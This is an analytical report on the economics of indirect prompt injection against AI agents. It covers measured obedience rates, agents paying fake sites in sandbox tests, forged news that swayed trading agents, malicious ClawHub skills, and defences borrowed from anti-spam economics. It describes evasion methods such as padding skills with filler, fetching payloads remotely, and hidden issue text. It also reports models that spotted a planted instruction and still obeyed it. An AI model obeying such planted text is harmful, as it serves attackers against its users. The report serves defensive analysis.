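| Large | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

The closed models, whose makers don't disclose their size, are OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. Two models can't represent all commercial assistants, and the 0.6% figure is five answers out of 800 runs. Resistance didn't improve steadily with size, since the large models obeyed injected instructions twice as often as the medium ones.

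The form of the page mattered more. Models obeyed in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on snapshots and 0.2% on raw responses. The researchers attribute this to plain text removing the signs that a sentence was hidden, so the model sees it as an ordinary part of the article. They also warn that the longer forms were too long for some models. A fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw ones failed, so the models had no chance to obey in those runs.

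The failed runs probably don't account for the gap between HTML and plain text. For HTML to have matched plain text, models would have had to obey the injections in about 14% of those runs, and no group of models came near that rate in any format. The highest was the small models' 8% on plain text. The comparison may even make plain text look safer than it is, because conversion to plain text normally drops headers and comments. If any of the 100 texts came from headers or comments, the model never received them, and the success rate for the texts it did read was higher than 3.9%.

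In six runs the model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway, for example by warning about the page and then switching to German as instructed.

To test whether models would act, Zscaler gave an agent tools for browsing and making payments, told it to help developers with coding problems, and ran it on the fake Python site in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) with no real money. Of the 26 models tested in this agent, four paid: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

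Four of the 26 models paid (15%), but Zscaler doesn't report how often each one did, so the success rate per attempt is unknown. SC Media quotes Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, who suspects that the scammers ask for $1 to $5 to stay under real agents' spending limits. The test can't show whether that works, because its agent had no spending limit.

The planted texts probably explain much of the difference from the summarising test. Most of those in Khodayari and colleagues' collection order the model to drop its job and do something silly, while the Zscaler text offers help with the job. A developer's agent that meets an error message has a reason to look for a fix, and the page offers one at a price that seems normal. Edelman and colleagues' experiments, described in the first section, are consistent with this, since models nearly always carried out a planted task that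 looked ordinary.

All 26 models recognised the fake DeBank site when Zscaler's researchers included the real site among the pages. The fake fooled GPT-5.4 when the pages included other sources but not the real site, and it fooled Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the model saw only the fake page.

### Whether models now ignore hidden text

Search-ranking consultants sometimes tell companies that hidden instructions no longer work. Myriam Jessier's *Hidden prompt injection*, published by Search Engine Land in 2025, says that "LLMs now ignore hidden prompt tricks." It cites filters and other safeguards that Microsoft, Google and Meta have described. Jessier also tested ChatGPT and Perplexity on an article containing a hidden request to print the word "cabbage" five million times, and both summarised the article as if the request weren't there.

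For crude texts and well-known assistants, the results mostly support her. GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 mini followed the planted instructions five times in 800 runs. But her own test couldn't have shown that hidden text never works. In the study, every group of models failed more than 2% of the time on plain text, so all five of the closed models' failures came from the 200 plain-text runs. At that 2.5% rate, two trials would both find nothing about 95% of the time.

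In plain text, a hidden sentence looks like any other, so hiding an instruction doesn't make models refuse it. Search Engine Land attributes the failure of the cabbage request to a filter that probably recognised its familiar opening phrase. A hidden sentence without such a phrase would get past that filter, as the email in EchoLeak got past Microsoft's.

Agents without the safeguards of the big assistants remain exposed. In a laboratory test for Forcepoint, described in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney hid text in emails and gave them to a single unguarded summariser. The text took over every run. A test of one unprotected system is weak evidence about Gmail or Copilot, but it is a fair warning to a company that connects a model to its inbox without adding safeguards.

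The claim is therefore sound advice for marketers, who want a trick that works on millions of strangers' assistants and would waste their time with most of these texts. But it doesn't assure security, because an attacker can look for a single weak agent and write a text for it.

### What the searches miss

Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or turn crawlers away, so it holds little from the large social networks. Google notes that people have found planted texts on social media, which it left for a separate study. Email, private documents and company chats don't appear in any web archive, and only the mail provider and the recipient can check email for planted texts.

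A site can also recognise a visiting agent and serve it a page that nobody else gets. A crawler that doesn't look like an agent would receive the clean version and record the site as harmless. Khodayari and colleagues list this among their study's limitations and call their count a lower bound.

All the searches that start from known phrases can miss texts in other languages, texts in code, and instructions inside an image. Most importantly, they can miss text that sounds like ordinary business, such as the EchoLeak email and the file that Forever Security found. Neither is likely to contain any of the known phrases, and both were in places that a web crawler doesn't visit.

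The reports of low sophistication may understate what attackers are doing. A careful attacker avoids the phrases that the searches look for and targets mailboxes and repositories where agents have more power. Web scans would mainly find people who don't mind being found, such as site owners who want to annoy AI companies and curious hobbyists. Google warns that the activity it observed may be only part of the total.

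It would be wrong, though, to assume that successful attacks are happening unseen. That claim is easy to make and hard to disprove. If a thief had found an injection that worked reliably, victims would eventually lose money or accounts, and some would trace the loss to their agent.

### What cheap planting has produced so far

Injections are so easy to plant that the public web holds thousands of copies of a few crude texts, most of them on the planters' own sites. The most common commercial aim is promotion. A business can leave a promotional injection on its own page and wait years for an agent to obey it. Google found one that seemed to come from an automated search marketing tool. Such tools could spread the practice to businesses that have never heard of prompt injection.

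Some planted injections try to steal money, but none of these scans documents an agent paying a scammer outside a test. The attacks known to work against widely used products, such as EchoLeak and those on the GitHub agents, came from researchers who focused on one target. Copying an injection takes little effort, but it doesn't make a weak one more effective, and the few people able to write an effective one may have easier ways to earn money.

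The Zscaler sites show how that could change. Their text was good enough for four models, and its author reused it under ten covers. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals are developing tools for such attacks on agents. If these tools work, a buyer will not need to know how to write convincing text, and the fixed cost will fall towards the price of the tool.

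## When a planted text pays for the attacker

Whether criminals will buy such tools depends on what a planted text earns. The attacker pays a fixed cost F for the wording and then c for each of n copies. Agents read each copy R times, a share s of those readings succeed, and each success is worth v. So:

profit = n(R × s × v − c) − F

One copy brings an average of R × s successes and earns an average of R × s × v. The part in brackets is what remains after paying for the copy. The formula treats all copies as equally good, but a comment on a busy page will be read more often than one on a dead forum. It also counts only money, so it is of little use for predicting what a site owner will do to annoy AI companies.

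An attacker who already has a working text has already spent F, so one more copy pays if R × s × v is greater than c. An attacker who hasn't started yet must also earn back F across all n copies, so n(R × s × v − c) must exceed F. When copies are free, this simplifies to n × R × s × v > F. Because n × R is the total number of readings, ten copies with a thousand readings each do as well as a thousand copies with ten each.

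### A $3 scam, with illustrative numbers

Suppose a planted text asks agents to pay $3 for a worthless licence. Only one in 100 agents that read it has a card or wallet to pay with, and 0.6% of those obey. The success rate over all readings is then 0.006%, or about one in 16,700, so the attacker earns an average of $0.00018 per reading.

These inputs are illustrative. The one in 100 is a guess, and the $3 is the price in the fake Python licence scam. The 0.6% is how often two commercial models followed planted texts when summarising pages, which may differ from how often they would pay.

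| What the attacker has to recover | Readings needed if 0.6% obey | Readings needed if 0.06% obey |
|---|---|---|
| A $10 domain | 55,600 | 556,000 |
| A $1 charge for posting one comment | 5,600 | 56,000 |
| A free comment | Pays from the first reading | Pays from the first reading |
| A fixed cost of $20, over all copies | 111,000 | 1,110,000 |

The last column shows what happens when developers make their models ten times as resistant. The comment with a $1 charge needs ten times as many readings to break even, which may be more than any comment gets. The free comment is still profitable, because any return exceeds its cost of zero. Better resistance therefore gives an attacker no reason to stop posting free copies of an existing text, but it can discourage the attacker from paying for a new one, since the $20 also takes ten times as many readings to recover.

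A planted comment pays from the first reading only on average. One that agents read 1,000 times earns an expected 18 cents but has a 94% chance of earning nothing. If posting takes two minutes of the attacker's time, valued at $10 an hour, the comment costs 33 cents and needs about 1,850 readings to break even on average. A script that posts comments would remove most of that cost, if the host site allows it.

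The other inputs can change the result far more than the success rate does. If the headphone maker earns $20 on a sale and its planted sentence wins one extra sale per 1,000 readings, each reading is worth 2 cents, over a hundred times what a reading is worth to the scammer. The maker also already has a page to put the sentence on. If a thief emails one person whose agent can reach a login worth $500, and the attack works 1% of the time, that single reading is worth $5.

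To make one more copy unprofitable, a defender would have to charge more than R × s × v for it. That threshold is 18 cents for the scam comment with 1,000 readings and $5 for the thief's email. A charge high enough to stop the thief would be far too high for ordinary mail.

### The price of a text that works

Attackers don't publish what they spend, so estimates of F come from researchers. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) give the lowest figure for a general-purpose tool in *Agent Against Agent*. They put the out-of-pocket cost of their automated red-teaming system (software that attacks agents to test them) at about $20, assuming the user already pays for the subscriptions it runs on. They say some rival methods can cost over $100. Fendley and colleagues' figure of $0.62 per GitHub workflow is lower, but it covers only tracing one target.

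Those amounts leave out the labour of building the systems, which is most of the cost of an attack like EchoLeak. Suppose a specialist spends a month on a text instead of earning $10,000 elsewhere. Recovering that sum would take about 56 million readings with the $3 scam, or 20 successes with $500 logins. So it makes sense that the careful attacks described so far target mailboxes and code repositories, while most of what people plant on web pages is copied.

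### Forged news for trading agents

Some people now let agents trade shares for them, and many of these agents may read the same public news, so a single post could be read thousands of times. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines what an attacker could do with only an account on a site such as X.

Their main test agent makes one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each decision. It receives the price, some technical indicators and the news for one of 15 US stocks, and answers buy, sell or hold with a number of shares. The researchers added one fabricated item to the news and counted a success whenever the answer changed. Fabricated information changed 62% of decisions over 3,750 runs, and injected commands changed 14% over 3,000 runs. Excluding commands to misuse tools, which this agent doesn't have, the second figure is 16%.

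All of this is a simulation on past prices. No real money moved, and the agents' orders had no effect on the market.

Most of the fabricated items are also not injections as defined here, because they make a claim and leave the agent to draw the conclusion. They are closer to the sales talk that Buecheler and colleagues tested. An agent that trades on news has little reason to obey a stranger's command, but it has good reason to act on a report that a chief executive has been arrested. That report changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every repetition. Removing either the named source or the urgent wording reduced the success rate to zero.

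A larger model didn't solve the problem. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of trials on the five strongest attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the fake items completely when the researchers labelled them as adversarial, but it changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared unlabelled at the top of the feed.

In the study, generating a post costs less than a cent, no matter how many agents read it. The attacker needs a separate post for each stock, since a post about one company changed the decision on another only 7% of the time, but the extra posts add little to the cost.

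The payoff is harder to get. A successful post made the agent trade about $16,000 of shares, most of the $20,000 it could spend. Wang and Saxena estimate that someone who traded just ahead of it might make roughly $10 per agent from the price movement. They didn't measure this, and they consider the figure too high for the larger companies in their test. If 1,000 agents read the post, the attacker could in theory make $10,000, but this takes capital, a brokerage account and fast execution. The attacker in the study has none of these, so they can decide what strangers' agents buy and still earn nothing. A trader with a brokerage account also leaves a record there of having bought just before the false report appeared.

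The victims didn't reliably lose money either. In a two-month replay, a daily campaign that pushed agents to buy left their accounts $1,309 better off on average than those of agents that saw no fake news, mostly because Micron's stock rose a lot. A campaign that pushed them to sell left their accounts $309 worse off. Here the attacker can get agents to obey but hasn't solved the harder problem of making money from it.

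### What spam earned

Email spam is the best-studied business in which sending one more message costs very little and hardly anybody responds. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) write that spam is profitable when the share of messages that lead to a sale, times the profit per sale, exceeds the cost of delivering one message. This is R × s × v > c for a message with one reader.

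To measure the share, they infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They ran some of the machines that relayed its orders and changed the links in those orders, so that people who clicked reached harmless copies of the spammers' sites. The three campaigns they followed sent over 469 million messages.

The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy. It sent 347,590,389 messages in 19 days, according to lecture slides on the study, also called *Spamalytics*. The researchers recorded 28 visits to the purchase page, or one for every 12.4 million messages. Actual sales may have been lower, because the copied shop never took payment details and some of the 28 might have changed their minds. The other two campaigns tried to get people to run a program that would infect their computers, and 541 did so out of about 122 million messages, or one in 226,000.

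Agents that can run commands are in the same position as the second group, whose computers could be infected without anyone buying anything. Infections happened about 55 times as often as purchases.

Low response rates didn't end spam. In *Spamalytics*, a short blog post that relies on a BBC report, Buytaert puts the revenue of large spam networks at more than $3.5 million a year. A success rate that looks hopeless to a defender may therefore be enough for an attacker, and the one in 16,700 in the example above is far better than the pharmacy's rate. However, the comparison favors the injection, because its rate is per reading, while the spam rate is per message sent, and many of those messages were never seen.

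Even tiny costs mattered to spammers. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of under $80 to pay someone to send a million messages. At $80, delivery would have cost $993 per pharmacy sale. The commission on such sales was 40% to 50%, so a customer would have had to spend around $2,000 or more to cover that, and presumably few did. Anyone who paid $80 per million would have lost money, so the campaign probably made sense only for someone who sent messages far more cheaply, such as the people who ran the botnet.

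Planting an injection by email costs $0.00008 per message at $80 per million, less than half of the $0.00018 that each reading by an agent is worth in the $3 scam. Unlike posting a free comment, emailing loses the attacker money if fewer than 44% of the messages reach an agent, and a spam filter like Gmail's would stop nearly all of a bulk mailing. If the success rate falls tenfold, the scam loses money even when every message arrives.

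### Why many cheap attacks never come

Many attacks that look easy and profitable hardly ever happen. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley argue that most internet users get through a year unharmed, despite poor security, because an attacker who targets millions of people spends effort on all of them and has to make a profit on average. Someone with one weak point therefore isn't necessarily worth attacking. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts it would open are worth.

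Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, develops the argument into several reasons, and they don't all carry over to agents equally well.

Herley argues that attacks always cost something. If one were free, criminals would run it against everyone all the time, and spam would crowd out all other traffic. Planting a text costs almost nothing, yet Khodayari and colleagues found planted texts on only about one page in 124,000, and few of those texts were meant to earn money. By Herley's logic, either planting has a cost that the price list omits, or the payoff is close to zero. For scams on the open web, the low payoff seems the more likely explanation at present, since few agents that read a random page can pay for anything.

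He also points out that attackers have to find the people worth attacking. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. By comparison, mammograms, after decades of work, give a positive result only about 14.5 times as often in women with cancer as in women without it. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that attacks which take effort for each user will reach only a tiny fraction of users.

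The attacker needs one success in 20 because each attempt costs something. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012), the costly attempts are attacks on people who yield nothing. The scam starts with a mass mailing, but a scammer then has to write to each person who replies, perhaps for weeks, and many of them never pay.

Herley's reason mostly fails for planted texts. When an agent reads a page and refuses, the attacker loses nothing. When an agent obeys, it fills in the payment form itself, so the attacker has no follow-up to do. The attacker can therefore tolerate a success rate at which a scammer who follows up by hand would lose money. Agents that outsiders can't see, such as a company's mail assistant, still get a little protection for the reason Herley gives.

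Language models also reduce the effort that each target takes. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) observes that attackers have mainly gone after software with many users, because a flaw in a program with a few hundred users wasn't worth finding. As the cost of finding flaws falls, these small targets could become profitable. The blog post *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, writes the paper's model as profit per exploit times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and building the exploit. This is the formula above with the cost of copies set to zero. If F falls from $10,000 to $20, an attack needs 1/500 as many successes to break even, so it may become worth writing a custom text for an agent that one small firm built for itself. This argument is still a forecast.

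An attacker who gets in must also turn that access into money, and this reason holds up best. Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed, and each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Recruiting mules limits the business more than stealing passwords does, and stolen bank logins sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. Hijacked computers in richer countries sold for $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each. An attacker who gets a stranger's agent to install malware may have gained something worth less than the $3 in the scam.

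Agents change this in a few cases. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can make a payment that no bank will reverse. An agent that handles a company's code may hold keys that an attacker can use directly, without a mule. A seller who plants promotional text doesn't have this problem, which may be why promotion is the most common purpose of the commercial texts found so far.

Sellers face a different problem, competition. Herley says that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide, so they attract rivals as well as defenders. If only one of three headphone makers plants a sentence asking to be ranked first, it may win sales from the other two. If all three do, the agent reads three competing requests, and none of the makers gains much. Each still has a reason to keep its sentence, because removing it alone would lose it sales, so planted texts could become common even when nobody profits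 from them.

### Each copy puts the template at risk

Each copy is free to plant but gives defenders another chance to notice the wording. If they add it to their filters, every other copy stops working too, and the attacker has to pay F again.

According to Kanich and colleagues, content filters forced spammers to build software that varied each message, and to send more messages. Lists of known spam senders forced them to send through hijacked computers. Of the 40,864 machines in the study that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one such list. Of the machines that were listed only after the researchers had seen them receive orders, half were listed within an hour and a half.

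To include this cost in the formula, suppose each copy has a probability q of getting the template blocked everywhere. The template then lasts for 1/q copies on average, and its earnings from those copies have to cover F. It pays for itself only if R × s × v is greater than c + q × F. A comment that is free to post therefore still costs the attacker q × F on average.

If the fixed cost is $20 and one copy in 1,000 leads to a block, each copy costs the attacker an average of 2 cents, and the comment in the $3 scam needs 111 readings to be worth posting. If defenders catch one copy in ten, the average cost rises to $2 and the comment needs about 11,100 readings. That is twice as many as it needs with the $1 posting charge, without defenders having to charge anyone.

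Defenders can also notice a template when an agent reads it, for instance if the agent's operator checks the logs. If each reading has a probability p of leading to a block, the attack is profitable only when s × v is greater than p × F, however many copies there are. In the example, the template has to last for 111,000 readings on average to break even. A provider that blocks it sooner makes the $3 scam unprofitable, provided the block reaches all the agents the attacker was counting on.

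That condition is easier to meet for agents than it was for email in one respect. Kanich and colleagues found that some mail systems stopped spam well, while many small ones apparently did not stop it at all. A few companies run the most widely used assistants, and each can block a wording for all its users at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. But a filter inside Copilot does not protect an agent that another company builds for itself, and an attacker can still use the blocked template against that agent.

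The calculation also assumes that a blocked template is expensive to replace. A language model can reword a text for a fraction of a cent, and if the new version still works and gets past the filter, the attacker pays that instead of F, so q × F falls to almost zero. A filter that matches particular phrases forces the attacker to reword the text, but one that detects what the text is meant to make the agent do may force the attacker to find a new method, which would cost more.

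Exposure matters least to the thief stealing logins worth $500 each. With a 1% success rate and a fixed cost of $10,000, the thief breaks even after 2,000 readings, each in a different person's mailbox, where few defenders are looking.

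## Adding cost at the moment of planting

To stop an attacker from planting one more copy, a charge would have to exceed 18 cents for the scam comment and $5 for the thief's email. Only someone who can refuse the text, such as a mail provider, a marketplace or a repository's maintainers, can impose it. They could require money, computing time, a wait, a deposit, or an account that the attacker stands to lose.

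### Postage paid in computing time

People have argued longest about such charges for email. Dwork and Naor (1993) didn't want a note to a friend to cost as much as a stamp, so in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* they proposed that the sender's computer solve a puzzle instead. The puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient's address, and it might take 10 seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. A solution for one recipient doesn't work for any other, so a message to a million people needs a million solutions.

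One of Dwork and Naor's puzzles asks for a square root modulo a large prime number. With a prime of the size they suggest, the sender's computer needs about a thousand multiplications to solve the puzzle, and the recipient's needs one to check the answer. Dwork and Naor saw that this would also stop bulk mail that people want, such as a conference telling authors whether it has accepted their papers. They therefore gave a central authority a secret shortcut to the puzzle, which it could use on a sender's behalf for a fee. Recipients could also exempt people who write to them often.

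Adam Back independently invented a similar system, Hashcash. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the date and a trial number, and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a string that looks random. The computer keeps changing the trial number until the string starts with enough zeros.

The puzzle has to be hard enough to make spamming unprofitable and easy enough for everyone else. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, tried to find such a setting. They estimated that running a spammer's computer costs no more than $1 a day: 50 cents for a $500 machine that lasts a thousand days, 25 cents for electricity and up to 25 cents for the connection. A spammer with 100 machines who wants to make a profit of $100 a day therefore needs each machine to bring in $2. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per message, that means sending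 40,000 messages a day from each machine, and a puzzle that takes 2.2 seconds to solve would keep a machine below that number.

But if the puzzle drove most spammers out, the rest could raise their prices. Advertisers once paid as much as 0.1 cents per message. If 0.003% of recipients buy, advertisers can afford that price for any product that makes at least $33 profit per sale. One fake medicine of the time sold for $59.95 and cost $2.50 to make. At 0.1 cents per message, a machine needs to send only 2,000 messages a day to bring in its $2, so the puzzle has to take 43 seconds per message.

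Laurie and Clayton thought it more realistic that spammers would use stolen computers, whose owners pay for the electricity. In that case, the puzzle costs spammers no money and can only limit how many messages they send. If spammers control a million machines, each machine must be limited to 250 messages a day to keep spam down to 1% of legitimate email, so each puzzle has to take 346 seconds, or nearly six minutes.

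The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, which is well below 2,000. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even on puzzles designed to run at similar speeds everywhere, the slowest machines took four times as long as the fastest. An average sender with a slow machine could therefore send only about eight times as much as usual before hitting the limit, or about four times as much with the 346-second puzzle. Laurie and Clayton checked these margins against one weekday's logs for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider.

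| Puzzle | Most a spammer's machine can send | Cost of one message at $1 per machine per day | Customers who send too much in a day | Customers who send too much in some hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 seconds | 2,000 a day | 0.05 cents | 0.62% | 5% |
| 346 seconds | 250 a day | 0.4 cents | 1.56% | 13% |

The hourly shares are higher because many people switch on a computer just before they send their mail, while a spammer's machine solves puzzles all day. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a puzzle on every email was infeasible. In their slides for a talk on the paper, they also calculated that charging one cent per legitimate email would cost $91 billion a year.

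Back objected on a cryptography mailing list (2004) that Laurie and Clayton's calculation ignored systems that require proof of work only for the first message from a stranger. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003), in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, had also asked for a 10-second proof only from senders the recipient doesn't know. Laurie replied in *3. Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that he and Clayton had wanted to test a pure system, and that exemptions might change the figures but would add many complications. Back's version does seem to burden honest users much less, since most of their mail goes to people who already know them. A job applicant or a small shop looking for customers would still have to compute a proof for each new contact.

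### One message instead of millions

Everyone in that debate was thinking of bulk mail, and a planted text that earns little per reading is similar. Each reading of the $3 scam is worth 0.018 cents, but solving a 43-second puzzle on a machine the attacker pays for costs 0.05 cents. Sent by email, the scam would lose money even if an agent read every message. The attacker could make money by using hijacked computers instead. At 346 seconds per puzzle, each one can send 250 messages a day, worth 4.5 cents if agents read them all. Hijacked computers have sold for 10 to 18 cents each, so the attacker would recover the price in two to four days.

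The thief with one well-chosen target expects $5 from a single email. The 346-second puzzle, which would have blocked 13% of the provider's customers in at least one hour, costs the thief 0.4 cents. A $5 puzzle would occupy a computer for five days, and honest senders would have to wait just as long to email someone for the first time. Prices have changed since 2004, but not enough to close a gap of more than a thousand to one. For the single email in EchoLeak, six minutes of computing would have been trivial next to the work of writing the text.

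Proof-of-work can make careless mass planting by email more expensive, but spam filters already do this fairly well. It offers almost no protection against a targeted attack on a well-equipped agent.

### Deposits that the recipient can keep

A deposit can be much larger than a stamp because honest senders get it back. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed that each recipient set a price for first contact. A stranger posts a bond of that amount, and the recipient reads the message and either returns the bond or keeps it. The sender's expected cost is the size of the bond times the chance of losing it. A $10 bond that recipients keep more than half the time would be enough against the thief.

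Loder and colleagues show that, under some conditions, a bond works better than a perfect filter. Suppose a message is worth $1 to the sender and wastes 10 cents of the recipient's time. A perfect filter blocks it, but with a 20-cent bond the sender can pay for the recipient's attention and both benefit. They note that a greedy recipient may set the price too high and turn away messages worth having. They cite a 2003 experiment by Kraut and colleagues in which charging postage for email led people to send fewer messages and choose recipients more carefully. The recipients didn't treat the postage as a sign that a message was worth reading.

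Bonds work less well when an agent reads the mail, because the recipient has to notice that a message was harmful before keeping its bond. Copilot never mentioned the EchoLeak email, so the employee would have had no reason to look for it. If the agent handled the bonds, the planted text could include an instruction to return the money. A mail provider could hold every deposit until investigators had time to find an attack, but Microsoft needed about four months to fix EchoLeak, and few strangers would leave $10 locked up for that long to send one email.

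John Levine, who writes the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, raised practical objections in *Attention Bonds* (2008). Fake banks would issue fake bonds. Payment systems would have to handle far more transactions than they were built for. PayPal processed about 500,000 payments a day, and bonds on only one message in a hundred would mean roughly a thousand times as many. A $2 deposit would be a large part of a week's spending money for a student in a poor country, who may not have a bank account to pay it from. He also expected swindlers to trick people into emailing them so they could keep the bonds. That trick gets easier with agents, because an attacker could plant text telling a mail assistant to write to the attacker's address, then keep the bond.

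In 2006 Yahoo and AOL planned to charge bulk senders a premium for direct access to inboxes. Van Alstyne told BU Today, in *How to Kill Spam Dead in Its Tracks*, that he expected this to reduce deceptive mail but increase advertising, since companies that could afford the fee would pay for access. Promotional prompt injections would probably survive a fee too, because a headphone maker could afford one that would make a $3 scam unprofitable.

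### Proof of who is sending

A defender can also require senders to show who they are. For email, a domain's owner can sign outgoing messages so that the receiving server can check that they came from that domain. This makes it harder to impersonate a colleague. But an attacker can register a new domain for $10 and sign messages from it. If each domain sends a thousand messages before filters block it, registration adds one cent to the cost of each message.

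Loder and colleagues thought strong identity would be part of any realistic answer to spam, though not a complete one. Their model assumes that an attacker can get new identities for almost nothing and that taking over an existing one is prohibitively expensive. The second assumption often fails. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. According to Wang and Saxena, the S&P 500 index lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes.

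Such a post could also fool an agent that trades on news. Wang and Saxena argue that a defender can't tell from a report's wording whether it is genuine, and has to look at where it came from or at the state of the market. In an earlier survey of 15 academic trading systems, they found none that both verified the origin of a news item and checked it against other outlets.

An operator could let its agent read only items signed by outlets on a list. That would shut out the attacker in the study, who has one public account. An attacker would instead have to hijack a listed outlet or get false news past its editors. The list would also exclude honest sources such as new publications, independent reporters and witnesses who post before any listed outlet does. The agent would trade later too, which matters if its owner bought it for speed.

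### Account rules on a skill marketplace

ClawHub is the marketplace for agent skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In 2026 it made publishing easy for newcomers, then tried to make it harder. *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in February the only restriction on publishing was a GitHub account at least one week old. The security firm Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight. Of those, 335 listed a fake prerequisite that led to a program for stealing passwords and keys from Apple computers. Criminals can rent that program for $500 to $1,000 a month, so a free account and a week's wait added very little to their costs.

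The age rule also delayed each account only once, however many skills it published. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The accounts needed twelve weeks of waiting in total, which they could do at the same time, and published an average of about 99 skills each. If each account could publish only one skill a week, the attackers would have needed almost two years with twelve accounts, or 1,184 accounts to publish everything in one week. They could have opened or bought more accounts, but their effort or expense would then have grown with the number of copies. The limit would also have made an honest developer wait ten weeks to release ten small tools.

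In February OpenClaw added automatic scanning by VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google. According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub compares a fingerprint of each uploaded skill with known files and sends unknown ones for analysis. It approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans everything daily. OpenClaw's maintainers said that a cleverly hidden injection might still get through.

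Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub failed to block between February and May 2026. One was an old attack with 22 megabytes of filler added, because many scanners skip very large files. The security firm JFrog disclosed it in March, and it was still available for download in mid-May. An attacker published two others on 17 May, using the same fake-prerequisite trick as the February campaign but with new servers. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other.

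Another of the five, which claimed to compare banks and brokers, got around the scan by keeping part of its content on an outside website. It told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 financial products from that site before answering any question, and to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without touching the skill that ClawHub had checked.

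These cases show that some ways around the scan take almost no effort. Adding filler to a file takes seconds, and the February trick still worked in May. The cases don't measure how many attacks the scanning prevented, since Unit 42 doesn't give the number of skills it examined, and attackers may have given up after ClawHub rejected their uploads.

ClawHub has since added account rules that forbid bulk publishing of near-identical listings, artificially inflated download counts, and new accounts created to get around a ban. OpenClaw checks publishers for signs of abuse every day, according to its *Moderation and Account Safety*. A publisher who crosses a threshold can get an automatic warning, and if they are still over it at the next scan after the deadline, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. These rules come closer to penalizing each copy, because an account that publishes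 more copies is more likely to get a warning. An attacker can respond by publishing a few copies from each of many accounts.

These checks also burden honest publishers when a scanner flags them by mistake. OpenClaw tells publishers to declare what access a skill needs, avoid obscure installation commands, and upload a fixed version if a scan blocks one. Reversing a ban requires an appeal. *Context Matters* (2026) points out that when marketplaces flag a large share of skills, either many skills are malicious or many of the alarms are false. It cites a study of 40,285 skills on another marketplace that judged 9% to have critical flaws. Blocking them all would have removed about 3,600 skills, some of which may have had honest authors.

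Skills flagged by two detectors are less likely to be false alarms. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) used one detector that first picks out suspicious passages and another that judges the full content. Of the 133 skills that both flagged, only 3 were false alarms. Skills that only the passage detector flagged accounted for 20 of the study's 27 false alarms, and most of those were harmless skills about security. A registry could block uploads that both detectors flag and pay a person to review those that only one flags.

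### Who may start a repository agent

On GitHub, a project's maintainers can make injections harder to plant by restricting whose text can start the agent. They could require that the author of an issue or pull request already be a contributor, or that a maintainer approve each run. GitHub's Copilot Agent already has a limit of this kind, but few AI add-ons do, so maintainers usually have to add the check to the workflow themselves.

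Such a limit would have stopped the simplest form of the attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents. But it delays newcomers' bug reports until a maintainer is free. It also makes the agent much less useful, since projects install one partly to avoid reading every stranger's issue.

Attackers can respond by looking harmless. Guan got past the Copilot Agent's limit by hiding text in an issue, so a maintainer who assigned the issue would have seen nothing wrong. Showing maintainers the raw text before they approve a run would make that trick harder. An attacker could also become a known contributor by first fixing a few spelling mistakes. That might take an evening per project, which is a lot of work for someone who wants to attack 4,000 repositories but not for someone after a single valuable key.

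Limiting who can start an agent is not enough if the agent still reads text from strangers. When a trusted maintainer asks an agent to summarise a long discussion, the agent reads every comment, including those by strangers. To prevent this, the workflow would have to leave out strangers' comments, which would also remove some of the information the maintainer wanted.

### Deleting copies and punishing their authors

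Services that host other people's text can also check uploads for hidden text. A job board, marketplace or document service can compare what a person would see with what software would extract. Deleting all hidden text would harm some users, because it includes image descriptions for blind readers and the searchable text behind scanned pages. Attackers would respond by writing in plain view, as EchoLeak's finders did. That would hurt someone promoting a product, because shoppers could read the injected text too, but it would hardly matter to someone sending a dull business email.

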